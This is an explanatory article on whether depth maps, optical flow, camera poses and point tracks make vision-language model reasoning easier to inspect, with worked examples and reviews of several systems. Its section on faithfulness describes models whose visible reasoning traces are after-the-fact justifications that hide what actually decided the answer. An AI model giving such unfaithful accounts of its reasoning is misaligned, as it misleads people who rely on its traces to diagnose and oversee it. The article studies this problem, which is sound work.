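# Do depth maps, optical flow and other visual intermediate steps make vision-language model reasoning easier to inspect?

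## What are geometric steps, and what would it mean to inspect a model through them?

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text, and sometimes images or actions. People use such models to describe photographs, answer questions about videos and control robots. Some recent models first work with a geometric description of the scene, then answer with that description available. This intermediate description is a geometric step. It can be a depth map (how far away everything is), an optical flow field (how each pixel moved), a camera pose or a set of point tracks. Researchers often call such steps interpretable because a person can look at a depth map and compare it with the room. Whether the word fits depends on what the person wants to learn from the comparison.

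### Tokens and chains of thought

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three parts that modern vision-language models share: a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model that reads and writes text, and a connecting mechanism that lets the language model use the vectors. These models process both text and images as tokens. A text token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. One common encoder design cuts the image into squares, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into one vector, called a visual token. At that size, an image of 640 by 480 pixels becomes 1,200 visual tokens.

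The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the visual tokens v and all the text so far, then picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text t₁, …, tₙ is therefore a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) · p(t₂ | t₁, v) · … · p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Intermediate steps can matter because a model conditions each token on everything that comes before it. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning in words before it commits to an answer. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (2025) notes that such written steps can significantly improve results in logic and mathematics. A geometric step puts a depth map or a camera pose in the same place. A model's trace is everything it produces or receives between the question and the answer, whether words, pictures or tokens. The answer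 can depend on the trace but doesn't have to, because a later token can have nearly the same probability whatever the earlier ones were.

### Four geometric quantities and one small scene

A short video shows a table with a red cup and a blue ball on it. The cup is 0.8 metres from the camera. The ball is to the left of the cup, 1.4 metres from the camera. Between one frame and the next, the camera slides 4 centimetres to the right without turning. The question is whether the cup or the ball is nearer.

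A depth map is an image that gives the distance from the camera to the surface visible at each pixel. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods, distinguishes two kinds. Metric depth is in real units such as metres, so the cup's pixels would hold values near 0.8 and the ball's values near 1.4. Relative depth is right only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. When both are unknown, if D is a valid map, then so is αD + β for any positive α. With α = 2 and β = 0.4, the cup would come out at 2.0 and the ball at 3.2. The cup still has the smaller number, which is enough to answer the question but not to plan a robot's reach. Systems also differ in whether nearer surfaces get smaller or larger numbers. *Ψ-0.6* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that stores inverse depth, one divided by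 the distance, so the nearer cup would get the larger number.

A depth map leaves out colour, names and everything behind the front surface. In this scene it would show two shapes on a receding plane, but it would not mark either as red or as a cup. Anyone who answers the question from the map has to check the picture to find out which shape is which.

Optical flow gives each pixel's horizontal and vertical displacement, in pixels, from one frame to the next. *FlowVLA* (2025), which presents a model for robot control, converts each pixel's two numbers into a colour, so that the flow field becomes an ordinary picture. When a camera slides sideways, near things move across the image faster than far ones. With an ordinary lens, the cup would shift about 35 pixels to the left and the ball about 20. Flow doesn't contain object names either, and *FlowVLA* counts its independence from object detectors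 as an advantage. Flow also leaves out the cause of the motion. If the ball had been rolling to the left, its pixels could have moved 35 places too, and the flow would not show that the ball was further away. If neither the camera nor the objects had moved, the flow would be zero everywhere and useless for this question.

Camera pose is the position and orientation of the camera, written as a rotation and a translation. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that recovers geometry from ordinary images and describes each camera with nine numbers: four for the rotation, three for the translation and two for the field of view, the angle that the lens takes in. Ψ-0.6 uses eight whole numbers for the change between two frames, with angles in degrees and translation in centimetres. For the sliding camera these would be roughly 49 and 38 for the field of view, three zeros for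 the rotation, and 4, 0, 0 for the translation. A slide of 4 millimetres would round to zero. The pose doesn't describe the cup, the ball or anything else in the scene, so it cannot answer the question alone. But someone who knows that the camera moved 4 centimetres and that the objects stood still can calculate distances from the flow.

A point track is the path of one physical point through the frames of a video, recorded as a pair of pixel coordinates per frame. *Particle Video Revisited* (Harley, Fang and Fragkiadaki, 2022) contrasts tracks, which locate a point in many frames, with optical flow, which locates each pixel only in the next frame. *AllTracker* (Harley, You and colleagues, 2025) also estimates whether the point is visible in each frame and how much confidence its position deserves. Linking flow fields end to end can also follow a point through many frames, but it fails when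 another object hides the point. In an example from *Online Long-term Point Tracking in the Foundation Model Era* (Aydemir, 2025), a child cycles behind a tree, and the linked flow loses the child and leaves every point stuck on the trunk.

In the example, the cup moves left faster than the ball and eventually passes in front of it. A track on the ball would then be marked "not visible", while a track on the cup would continue. Together with the tracked positions, this shows that the cup is nearer without any distance measurements, because an object must be nearer than whatever it hides. Tracks leave out colour, names and everything between the chosen points.

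### The case for geometric steps

Aw and colleagues argue for such steps. They describe geometric quantities as lower-dimensional projections of the world, which drop incidental visual detail and keep shape, motion and viewpoint. In their format, a 16-by-16 patch of the picture takes four code numbers, and the same patch of a depth map or flow field takes two. A frame of 1,200 patches therefore takes 4,800 codes for the picture and 2,400 for the depth map, while the camera pose takes only eight values. At half the size of the picture, a depth map is low-dimensional in a weaker sense than the pose, and a person still has to interpret it as an image.

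The argument also relies on geometry being separate from appearance. Painting a cup green does not change its distance, so it should not change the depth map. Aw and colleagues expect that a model learning from geometric quantities such as depth might generalize better to objects and rooms it did not see in training.

For inspection, the most important claim is that geometric steps concern facts people can measure. A tape measure will show whether the ball is 1.4 metres away. Aw and colleagues point out that the quantities also constrain one another, because depth, camera motion, flow and tracks of the same scene have to agree. If the camera slid sideways while the objects stood still, each object's distance times its displacement in the image should give the same number, and here it does (0.8 × 35 = 28 and 1.4 × 20 = 28). If the depth map had put the ball at 1.0 metre, the product would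 have been 20, showing that the map was wrong, the flow was wrong, or the ball had moved. The sentence "the ball is a little further back" can't be checked this way because it contains no numbers.

Instead of using geometric steps, a model can reason by generating whole pictures, which people can look at but which are bulky, or by using latent tokens, which are compact but hard to inspect. Latent tokens are vectors of numbers, not words, that the model places in its own reasoning. Aw and colleagues place their geometric tokens between these two options and write that the intermediate predictions "can be inspected to diagnose errors". *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* also aims for reasoning that is compact and that people can inspect. Its model reasons in latent tokens, which a second network, called a decoder, can turn into pictures such as depth maps on request. The paper promises users a view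 of the model's "visual thinking process".

There is evidence that a model's verbal account can drift from the scene. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) split the written reasoning of several vision-language models into sentences that describe the image and sentences that draw inferences. Claude 4 Sonnet then checked each description against the picture. On one set of perception questions, a model with seven billion parameters got 8.4 per cent of its descriptions wrong. This figure is an estimate, since Claude's ratings matched those of human annotators only fairly well (a correlation of 0.69). More importantly, models sometimes gave a right answer after a wrong description, or a wrong answer after a right description. Uppaal and colleagues report that such errors most often occur because the model attends too little to the image and lets what usually appears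 in text override what is in the picture.

This is a good reason to distrust words, but it does not show that geometric steps drift less. Aw and colleagues also had their model predict the optical flow that would result if an object moved as instructed, which is harder than measuring a scene. The scenes were simulated, so the true flow was known. In the best configuration, 56.4 per cent of the predictions had an average error within 40 per cent of the true displacement. A geometric step can evidently be quite wrong, but its advantage over a sentence is that someone with the true values can work out how wrong it is.

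### Four questions inside the word "interpretable"

Someone who calls a geometric step interpretable may have any of four things in mind:

- Can a person read the step?
- Is it correct?
- Does the answer depend on it?
- Does it leave out something else that decided the answer?

A person can tell whether a depth map is readable, meaning that its content can be understood, by looking at it. They can check whether it is correct by measuring the scene with a tape measure or a depth sensor. Dependence and omission concern the model's computation, so studying the map gives no information about either.

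The distinction comes from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Uppaal and colleagues instead use "faithful" to describe a description that is true to the image, which is a matter of correctness. A correct explanation can still be unfaithful. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes of models that explain their answers about images in words, an explanation can be convincing and objectively correct even though the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

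The cup and the ball show how this could happen with a depth map. Suppose the model produces a map with the cup at 0.8 metres and the ball at 1.4, and answers "the red cup". A person can read the map, and the tape measure confirms it. But suppose also that in the training questions the object named first was usually the right answer, and that the model picked up this habit. Two experiments would expose it:

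1. Replace the map with one that puts the ball at 0.8 metres and the cup at 1.4, and leave the video and the question alone. The model still answers "the red cup", so its answer does not depend on the map.
2. Restore the original map and ask which is nearer, the blue ball or the red cup. Now the model answers "the blue ball", although the map is as correct as before. The order of the names decided the answer, and a depth map has no place in which the order of names could appear.

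Uppaal and colleagues diagram the same possibility for written reasoning. One path runs from the model's internal features through the chain of thought to the answer. Another runs directly from the features to the answer, which makes the chain of thought a justification after the fact.

A model's answer can also depend on a depth map that leaves out other factors behind the answer. For example, a model might follow the map when the two distances differ by half a metre or more, but fall back on the order of the names when they are nearly equal. In the scene with the cup and the ball, swapping the distances in the map would change its answer, but an investigator who ran only that test would miss the model's use of name order. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that written reasoning can also omit factors that were critical to the model's final answer. Some omission is unavoidable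 with a depth map, because the model has to match the word "cup" to one of the two shapes somewhere outside the map.

Aw and colleagues want to use these steps to diagnose errors, which requires more than a step that people can read. If the map wrongly puts the ball at 0.5 metres and the model answers "the blue ball", the map explains the mistake only if the answer came from the map. In *Chain-of-Image Generation*, Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2025) require each stage of a picture drawn in stages to be readable and to have a causal effect on the final picture. They call monitoring meaningless without that causal link, and it may even be worse than meaningless. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful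 explanation may be the worst case there, because it leads the judge to trust the model wrongly.

Testing whether the answer depends on a step requires an intervention, which changes that step while the rest stay fixed and records what happens to the answer. Swapping the two distances was one such intervention. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) likewise stresses systematic intervention over people's impressions of an explanation. But these tests are proxies, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating them is still an open problem.

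A trace can improve accuracy without being faithful. After further training on MindCube, a benchmark of spatial questions, Ψ-0.6 answered 68.7 per cent correctly from images alone and 76.3 per cent with camera poses added. The poses were useful on average, but this doesn't show that any particular answer followed from them. Conversely, a model that always follows its depth map can have a faithful trace and still answer wrongly when the map is wrong.

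## How does a geometric step get into a model's reasoning?

When a depth map wrongly puts the blue ball at 0.5 metres, anyone who wants to diagnose the error first needs to know which network produced the map. In current systems there are three possibilities:

- An extractor, which is a separate vision model, computed the map, and the vision-language model received it as an extra input. The mistake is the extractor's. The vision-language model may have judged the distance correctly from the picture, or may never have judged it at all.
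- The vision-language model wrote the map itself, as a string of discrete tokens, before it wrote the answer. The wrong distance is its own prediction.
- The model reasoned in latent tokens, and a decoder turned them into a map. The mistake may lie in the latent tokens or in the decoder.

Supplied, written and latent steps can look identical on a screen, each appearing as a question, a depth map and an answer. A model can also ignore a map whether it wrote the map or received it, so knowing the map's origin isn't enough to tell whether the answer depends on it.

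### Maps from an extractor

The easiest way to add a geometric step is to run an extractor and show its output to an existing model. Zhou, Ling and Dai (2026), in *Gen-VCoT*, built a pipeline of this sort from three models. SAM, a segmentation model, receives an 8-by-8 grid of points and outlines the object it finds at each one. Marigold, a depth estimator, makes five depth maps and averages them, and the pipeline paints the result in rainbow colours from red (near) to violet (far). Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, then gets the original picture, the coloured outlines, the coloured depth map and the question, plus a sentence that explains the colours. In symbols, the answer is

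A = F(I, M_seg, M_depth, Q)

where F is Qwen2-VL, I the picture, M_seg and M_depth the two maps, and Q the question. Because F still receives I, it can answer from the picture and ignore both maps.

Two separate models, SAM and Marigold, produce the segmentation and depth maps, and Qwen2-VL has no part in drawing either one. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless call the system generative and say that it makes no external tool calls. An error in the depth map is therefore evidence about Marigold rather than about Qwen2-VL's reasoning.

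On one synthetic scene with 19 questions, the pipeline got 15 right and Qwen2-VL with the picture alone got 13. The paper's headline gain of 50 per cent in depth perception is a rise from two right answers to three, out of four. On 80 questions about simple scenes of coloured solids, adding the maps lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 85.0 per cent to either 70.0 or 62.5 per cent (two of the paper's tables give different figures). When Zhou and colleagues replaced the maps with a written list of each object's colour, shape, size, material and position, accuracy was 91.2 per cent.

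This is weaker evidence against depth maps than it looks, because only one of the 80 questions concerned spatial relations. Another 76 asked whether an object was present, how many there were or what colour something was, and those answers could almost be read off the written list. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that Marigold found no meaningful depth in such artificial scenes. It still produced a map, and neither Qwen2-VL nor a human reader could have told from the rainbow colours whether the depths were meaningful.

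### A world model that learns about geometry

Gen-VCoT always runs the same steps unless a separate program makes it skip some. A group at Stanford wanted a model that picks the steps that suit the question. Their system, Ψ-0.6, was developed from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change.

Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, trained the original network on 1.4 trillion tokens of internet video. It cuts each frame into patches and puts a pointer in front of each one, a token that gives the patch's place and time. A sequence therefore runs pointer, content, pointer, content:

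p₀, v₀, p₁, v₁, p₂, v₂, …

Since every patch has its own address, the network can predict patches in any order and from any subset of the others. For example, it might be given the whole first frame and three patches of the second, then predict the rest.

The method, which the researchers abbreviate to PSI, then repeats a cycle of three steps. First, the network learns to predict video. Next, the researchers extract geometry from it by changing one small thing in the input, running the prediction again and comparing the two results. To get optical flow, they alter the appearance of a point in the first frame and find where the alteration turns up in the second. To get depth, they simulate a shift of viewpoint, using the same principle as the sliding camera in the example of the cup and the ball. Finally, they turn these flow fields and depth maps into tokens, insert them between the frames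 in the training sequences and continue training the same network, which can then predict flow from frames or frames from flow.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much geometry a plain video predictor learns. The researchers trained one on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, without depth labels. They extracted depth by computing the flow between a left-eye and a right-eye view. The model correctly picked the further of two points more than 90 per cent of the time.

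Depth obtained in this way is evidence about the network itself, because no other model supplied the values. For Ψ-0.6, however, Aw and colleagues took the depth maps and camera poses in the training data from the extractor Depth Anything 3, and the flow fields from AllTracker. Ψ-0.6 therefore learned to write depth maps by training on another model's, and it may have learned that model's systematic errors too.

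Ψ-0.6, which has about eight billion parameters, adds text to the mixture. Pictures, camera poses, depth, flow and text share one vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. The same token number can represent a patch of depth or a piece of a word, so each token also carries a label, called a channel, that shows which is meant. A single network can therefore take a depth map as input, produce one as output, or do both in sequence.

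### Learning which maps to ask for

Aw and colleagues trained Ψ-0.6 to choose among geometric steps. Given a video and a question, the model first writes a short list of requests, called a notation. For example, it writes d₀, c₂→₃, f₂→₃ to request depth in the first frame, then the camera motion and optical flow between two later frames. The requested items are added to the input, alongside the video and the question, before the model answers.

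Two of the developers had tried the idea earlier in a student course project at Stanford. In that version, off-the-shelf extractors computed every depth map, flow field and pose, and the model only chose among them.

The training needs a measure of how much a notation helps. Let v be the video, q the question, a the correct answer and z a notation. The loss is

ℓ(z) = −log p(a | v, q, z)

which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The advantage of the notation is the loss with images only minus the loss with the notation:

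A(z) = ℓ(images only) − ℓ(z)

If a depth map raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.60, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51 and the advantage is 0.18. A map that lowers that probability has a negative advantage.

The students collected roughly 220,000 video-questions, most of them made by turning video captions into questions and answers. For each one they drew 64 candidate notations with up to six items apiece and computed the loss for every candidate, about 14 million in all. From the ten best candidates that beat images alone, they drew one at random, with weight

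exp(−ℓ(z)/0.5 − 0.01·|z|)

where |z| is the number of items. A candidate whose loss was 0.1 lower thus had a 22 per cent better chance of selection, and each extra item cost about one per cent. They then trained the model to write the selected notation when it saw that video and question. The trained model's way of choosing is its policy.

They tested the policy on about 1,000 held-out videos from each of four collections. OpenVid and PE contain varied video with descriptive captions. SSv2 has short clips of people doing things with objects, and EgoDex has first-person video of hands at work. They compared the policy with using images only and with choosing a notation at random. The last column below is the random notation's improvement over images only, divided by the learned policy's improvement.

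| Test set | Loss, images only | Loss, random notation | Loss, learned policy | Share of the gain already achieved at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVid | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 97% |
| SSv2 | 0.489 | 0.409 | 0.390 | 81% |
| EgoDex | 2.655 | 2.552 | 2.438 | 47% |
| PE | 0.738 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 81% |

On three of the four sets, most of the benefit came from having some geometric input rather than from choosing it well. On OpenVid, the policy's choice of notation beat a random one on 51 per cent of questions, and the difference in average loss was not statistically significant. On EgoDex, the exception, the policy's choice beat a random one on 67 per cent of questions and accounted for about half of the gain.

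It's also unclear why a random notation helps so much. Any depth map or flow field of the scene may contain something useful, or the model may answer better when its input has extra tokens in a format it knows from training, whatever their content. One could test this by giving the model depth and flow from a different video. If the loss fell just as much, the content would not matter. The students report no such control, and their random notations aren't one, because the values still came from the right video. Longer notations tended to help more, which fits both explanations.

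These results come from a course project that had one round of training, used no outside benchmarks and reported losses instead of accuracies. The later work on Ψ-0.6 fills some of these gaps. Aw and colleagues added a stage in which the model tries 16 notations per question and learns from the same difference in loss. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 per cent on held-out questions and 9.0 per cent on four benchmarks that the model had not trained on. These gains are relative, so 9.0 per cent would take a model from 50.0 to 54.5 per cent accuracy. Both figures compare the policy with answering from the video alone, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing between notations.

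### What a reader learns from a notation

Given the video of the cup and the ball, the student version might write d₀, receive a correct depth map and answer "the red cup". A reader of this trace learns that the model requested depth for the first frame and which map it received. That is useful for some purposes, such as noticing when the model has received a wrong map.

The extractor would have made the same map even if the vision-language model had never processed the video, so the map doesn't show how the model perceived the scene.

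Training rewarded notations that made the correct answer more likely, by whatever route, so a request for depth also doesn't show why the model made it. A model might request depth because it compares distances on the map, or because its answers to "which is nearer" questions happen to improve when depth tokens are present. Aw and colleagues find some of the choices easy to interpret. For instance, questions about repeated actions can prompt a series of flow fields, and questions about the observer's movement can prompt depth and camera motion. Sensible requests are encouraging, but the model could make them and then answer from the pictures instead.

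It is hard to establish where the values in Ψ-0.6's intermediate steps come from. Aw and colleagues present the steps as the model's own and contrast them with the outputs of external tools. In their technical appendix, they say only that the selected elements "are assembled" with the video and the question before the answer is scored. They don't say there whether the model or an extractor filled in the values during that training. A reader would need to know this before using a depth map to diagnose the model's perception.

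### How a depth map becomes a string of tokens

A language model's vocabulary ordinarily contains only pieces of text. Bigverdi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Tokens Enhance Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, showed how to extend it to depth maps. They used a VQVAE, a network that compresses pictures into a short code. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the depth map into a grid of vectors, each of which describes one region.
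2. The network compares each vector with a codebook of 128 learned vectors and replaces it with the nearest one.
3. The map is now a string of codebook numbers, such as 17, 17, 92, 5.
4. A decoder rebuilds a depth map from the numbers. Training adjusts the whole network until the rebuilt map resembles the original.

The researchers then added the codebook numbers to the vocabulary of LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters. An extractor supplied the example depth maps. The model first learned to write a depth map's tokens when given a picture, and then to write them as a step toward an answer, such as "point D is closest to the camera."

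The code loses detail because each number has only 128 possible values, or seven bits of information, so two surfaces assigned to the same codebook entry become indistinguishable. If cups at 0.80 and 0.82 metres were assigned the same number, nobody could tell from the tokens which was nearer. Ψ-0.6 uses a finer code, in which each number has 64,000 possible values.

A person can't read tokens like "17, 17, 92, 5" and has to look at the picture the decoder makes from them. The decoder gets no other information about the scene, so the picture is a fair rendering of the model's output. It may make the output look slightly better than it is, because the decoder in Ψ-0.6 combines neighbouring patches and can smooth over places where the tokens don't quite fit together.

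Bigverdi and colleagues tested their model by marking two to five points in a picture and asking which was closest to the camera. Averaged over the four versions of the test, the original LLaVA got 39.1 per cent right. After ordinary training on such questions it got 55.2 per cent, and with depth tokens 61.6 per cent. The tokens helped more as the number of points increased. With two points, the model that wrote depth tokens did worse than the one with ordinary training, at 64.5 per cent against 68.5, but with five points it did better, at 54.8 against 41.1.

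The comparison doesn't show that the depth tokens in the trace produced the gain, because only the model that used them had also been trained to generate depth maps. That training may have improved its depth perception in general, so it might have answered just as accurately without generating a map.

The same experiments also tested a step supplied by an external vision tool. When GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could call the tool, its score rose from 58.1 to 70.2 per cent on the two-point task but fell from 32.2 to 26.6 per cent on the five-point task. Access to a tool evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it supplies.

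A model can also write geometry as ordinary text instead of a picture code. In *VLM3*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard vision-language model with four billion parameters to do this. When asked how far the pixel at a given position is from the camera, the model replies with a distance. They resized the input pictures as if the same lens had taken them all, and numbered pixel positions from 0 to 2,000 whatever the picture's size. The model scored 0.90 on a standard measure of depth accuracy, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier vision-language model, and matched a specialised extractor. Training also raised its score on a measure of camera pose from 5 to 94 per cent.

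A person can read a sentence such as "the ball is 1.4 metres away" without a decoder and check it with a tape measure. However, Cai and colleagues tested these numbers only as final answers, not as steps towards another answer. Their results show that a model can have the ability to write accurate geometric steps in words.

### What happens when a model works from its own picture

Aw and colleagues tried one such route on MindCube, the benchmark of spatial questions. A typical question gives several photographs of a scene and asks what someone would see after turning left. The model, Ψ-0.6, estimated the camera motion between the photographs, picked the photograph that matched the turn, and read the answer from it. This raised its accuracy from 51.3 to 57.7 per cent without any training on the benchmark. A person can follow each step and see, for example, that the model wrongly picked the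 photograph taken after a right turn. The researchers, not the model, chose these steps in advance.

*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, which asks about something that hasn't happened yet. The model is given a picture of a room with coloured dots on certain objects. The question describes a movement, such as pushing a table half a metre to the right, and asks about the result, for example whether the table will hide the chair or which objects will be near it. Ψ-0.6 can answer in stages. It writes the optical flow that the movement would cause, generates the resulting picture, and answers from that picture.

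The stages lowered Ψ-0.6's accuracy from 55.7 per cent when it answered directly to 50.7 per cent when it imagined the outcome first. A version trained specifically for direct answers got 73.1 per cent right. Guessing would get 35.8 per cent.

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the generated pictures and the pattern of errors. Accuracy fell by 18.2 points on questions that require counting nearby objects and by 10.6 on questions about which object is closer, but did not change on questions about left and right. In one of their examples, the generated picture is missing the dot that marks a garbage can, so a question about that object has nothing in the picture to refer to. They conclude that the model's pictures preserve rough layout but lose the exact positions and identities that counting requires.

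Here, as advocates of written steps promise, people inspected the step, found a defect and could connect it to wrong answers. Their diagnosis is plausible but rests on a pattern across question types and a printed example. Liu and colleagues could have tested it by restoring the missing dots and asking the questions again. They report that strong models generally do better when shown the true outcome, at least in real photographs, which suggests that a more accurate picture would help.

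### One trace with several origins

A single trace can combine supplied values with values that the model predicted. Zhang, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Camera Pose from Perspective Descriptions for Spatial Reasoning*, present a system called CAMCUE that starts from a camera pose. It receives four photographs of a room, the camera pose for each one, and a description of a fifth viewpoint in words, such as "to the right of the stove, facing the windows". It has to answer a question about what someone would see from there. CAMCUE works as follows:

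1. It combines each photograph with its known camera pose.
2. It predicts the pose that the description refers to. An added component reads the text and the photographs and produces the sixteen numbers of a 4-by-4 matrix, which contains the rotation and the translation.
3. A separate network, LVSM, renders the view from that pose.
4. The vision-language model looks at the rendered view along with the photographs and answers.

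The model receives the four original poses and predicts the fifth as a matrix of continuous numbers rather than as text tokens. Another network renders the view.

Zhang and colleagues measured what each part contributes on 508 test questions, with Qwen2.5-VL as the vision-language model:

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 71.06% |
| Trained on questions and answers only | 71.26% |
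| Also trained to predict the pose, no rendered view | 72.44% |
| Full system with the rendered view | 80.12% |
| True view in place of the rendered one | 87.20% |

Learning to predict the pose added six correct answers out of 508, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the rendered view produced another 39. This fits the design, in which the predicted pose affects the answer only through the rendered view. In a trace without a rendered view, a correct pose followed by a correct answer does not show that the answer came from the pose.

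The predicted poses are mostly only roughly accurate. When GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, 91.5 per cent of the predicted rotations were within 20 degrees of the truth, but only 19.3 per cent were within 5 degrees. With descriptions by human annotators, the figures were 100 and 30.1 per cent. For a lens with a 60-degree field of view, a 20-degree error pushes about a third of the intended view out of the frame.

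The separate pose helps locate errors. If CAMCUE answers wrongly and the predicted pose faces the wrong wall, the error occurred when the system converted the description into a pose. If the pose is right but the rendered view is missing a window, the error came from LVSM. If both are right, the vision-language model misinterpreted an accurate picture. Zhang and colleagues also tried Nano Banana, an image generator that produces the requested view directly from the photographs and description. With its pictures, accuracy fell to 66.73 per cent, below the original model's, while a stronger version of the generator reached 76.77 per cent. The generated views often had the wrong layout or viewing direction. Without a pose to check, it's harder to tell whether the generator used the wrong viewpoint or drew the room badly.

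### Latent tokens

The latent tokens in *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* are less restricted than perception tokens. Each perception token for depth is an entry in a codebook for representing depth maps. Latent tokens have no such codebook, so they can hold information that the decoded depth map doesn't show, and the answer may depend on that information.

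## What can a person check in a depth map, a flow field or a camera pose?

When a trace contains a depth map, a camera pose and a flow field, a person can check them against one another without access to the room. This is the strongest advantage of geometric steps over words. For the camera that slid sideways past the cup and the ball, multiplying each object's distance by its displacement was enough for the check. A more general formula also covers cameras that turn or move forward.

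### How depth and pose predict flow

For anything that stands still, depth and camera motion determine where it will appear in the next frame. A pixel p with depth D moves to the pixel p′ given by

p′ ∝ K (R · D · K⁻¹ p + t)

Here p is the pixel's position, written as three numbers (horizontal position, vertical position, 1). K is the matrix of the camera's internal parameters (its focal length in pixels and the position of the image centre). D is the distance along the direction in which the camera points. R and t are the rotation and translation that convert positions relative to the first camera into positions relative to the second. ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide the resulting three numbers by the third.

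Take the cup and the ball again, with rounder numbers. The focal length is 500 pixels and the image centre is at (320, 240). The camera slides 0.1 metres to the right without turning, so R changes nothing and t is (−0.1, 0, 0), because the scene shifts to the left as seen from the camera. The cup is 2 metres away and appears at pixel (420, 240). Its new position follows in four steps:

1. K⁻¹ turns the pixel into a direction. Since (420 − 320) / 500 = 0.2, the direction is (0.2, 0, 1).
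2. Multiplying by the depth gives a point in space, (0.4, 0, 2), which is 40 centimetres to the right and 2 metres ahead.
3. Adding t gives (0.3, 0, 2).
4. K turns the point back into a pixel, at 500 × 0.3 / 2 + 320 = 395.

The cup has moved 25 pixels to the left. When the camera slides sideways without turning, an object's shift in pixels is the focal length times the slide distance, divided by the object's depth, so the ball at 4 metres moves 500 × 0.1 / 4 = 12.5 pixels.

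If the depth map puts the cup nearer but the flow field shows the ball moving further, and both objects stood still, at least one step is wrong. The contradiction alone doesn't show which, but the pattern of mismatches across the image helps. If the pose wrongly gives the slide as 0.2 metres, the formula predicts 50 and 25 pixels, twice the flow shown for every object in view. A mismatch only at the ball suggests that its depth or flow is wrong, or that the ball rolled.

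When the camera turns in place, as when it pans on a tripod, flow can confirm the pose but gives no information about the depth map. Here t is zero, so D multiplies all three numbers equally and the final division removes it. A one-degree turn shifts both the cup and the ball by about 9 pixels, whatever their distances.

Real estimates are also noisy. In *GeoReader*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of Depth Anything 3, which supplied the depth maps and poses for training Ψ-0.6. On test images from three collections of indoor scans, its depths were off by 6 to 9 per cent on average, its rotations by about 3 degrees and its camera positions by 11 to 18 centimetres. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a rotation error of 3 degrees moves a point by about 26 pixels, which is more than the cup's displacement. These pose errors are relative to the first image of each question, which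 may come from much earlier in a video, so the errors between neighbouring frames are probably smaller. Even so, a reader should expect some mismatch in a good trace. The reader can use the check to detect a depth map that swaps a cup at 2 metres with a ball at 4, but not to confirm the order of objects at 2.0 and 2.1 metres, because their predicted displacements differ by little more than a pixel.

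### A consistent trace can have the wrong scale

Doubling every depth and the camera's movement doubles everything inside the brackets of the formula, and the final division cancels the change. If the camera slides 0.2 metres, a cup at 4 metres and a ball at 8 metres still move 25 and 12.5 pixels. Depth, pose and flow are then consistent even though every distance is wrong, so a person can trust only the order of the objects, as with a relative depth map.

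A person needs a known length to detect such an error, because the formula alone can't reveal it. For example, a cup 10 centimetres tall covers 25 pixels at a distance of 2 metres. If the depth map puts it at 4 metres, the same 25 pixels imply a cup 20 centimetres tall, which most people would find odd. People can make the same check with doors and chairs, since they know their usual sizes.

Extractors do make errors of this kind. In *DepthEvidence*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the outdoor version of Depth Anything V2 on SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor images. Its depth estimates were within 25 per cent of the true distance for almost none of the pixels. In *One Scene, Two Depths*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the three sizes of the outdoor version correctly ordered between 82 and 94 per cent of point pairs by depth on a benchmark of mostly unambiguous scenes. The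 two tests used different images, so the comparison is rough, but the results are consistent with a map that has roughly the right shape and a badly wrong scale.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when a system has worked to produce it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues, in *SpatialTrackerV2*, present a network that estimates depth, camera poses and point tracks together. It first stretches and shifts the depth map to fit the poses:

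aligned depth = a · D + b

where the network itself chooses a and b. It then repeatedly updates the tracks and adjusts the poses, so that each point's position in space, projected into the image, comes closer to the pixel where the tracker found it. The gap between the two positions, called the reprojection error, falls quickly over the rounds. Joint estimation seems to help accuracy: the system had the lowest average depth error among the methods that Xiao and colleagues compared on four video collections. But someone who recomputes the reprojection error at the end is checking the very quantity that the procedure tried to make small. Comparing steps from separate extractors is a harder test, because those extractors had no opportunity to adjust to each other.

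### Reprojecting a frame, and following flow there and back

A person who has no flow field can still test depth and pose against the video. Software applies the formula to every pixel of the first frame, paints each pixel's colour at its predicted position, and lays the result over the real second frame. If the painted cup lands 10 pixels from the real one, the cup's depth or the camera pose is wrong. The error appears as a double outline, so a person can see it without calculating anything.

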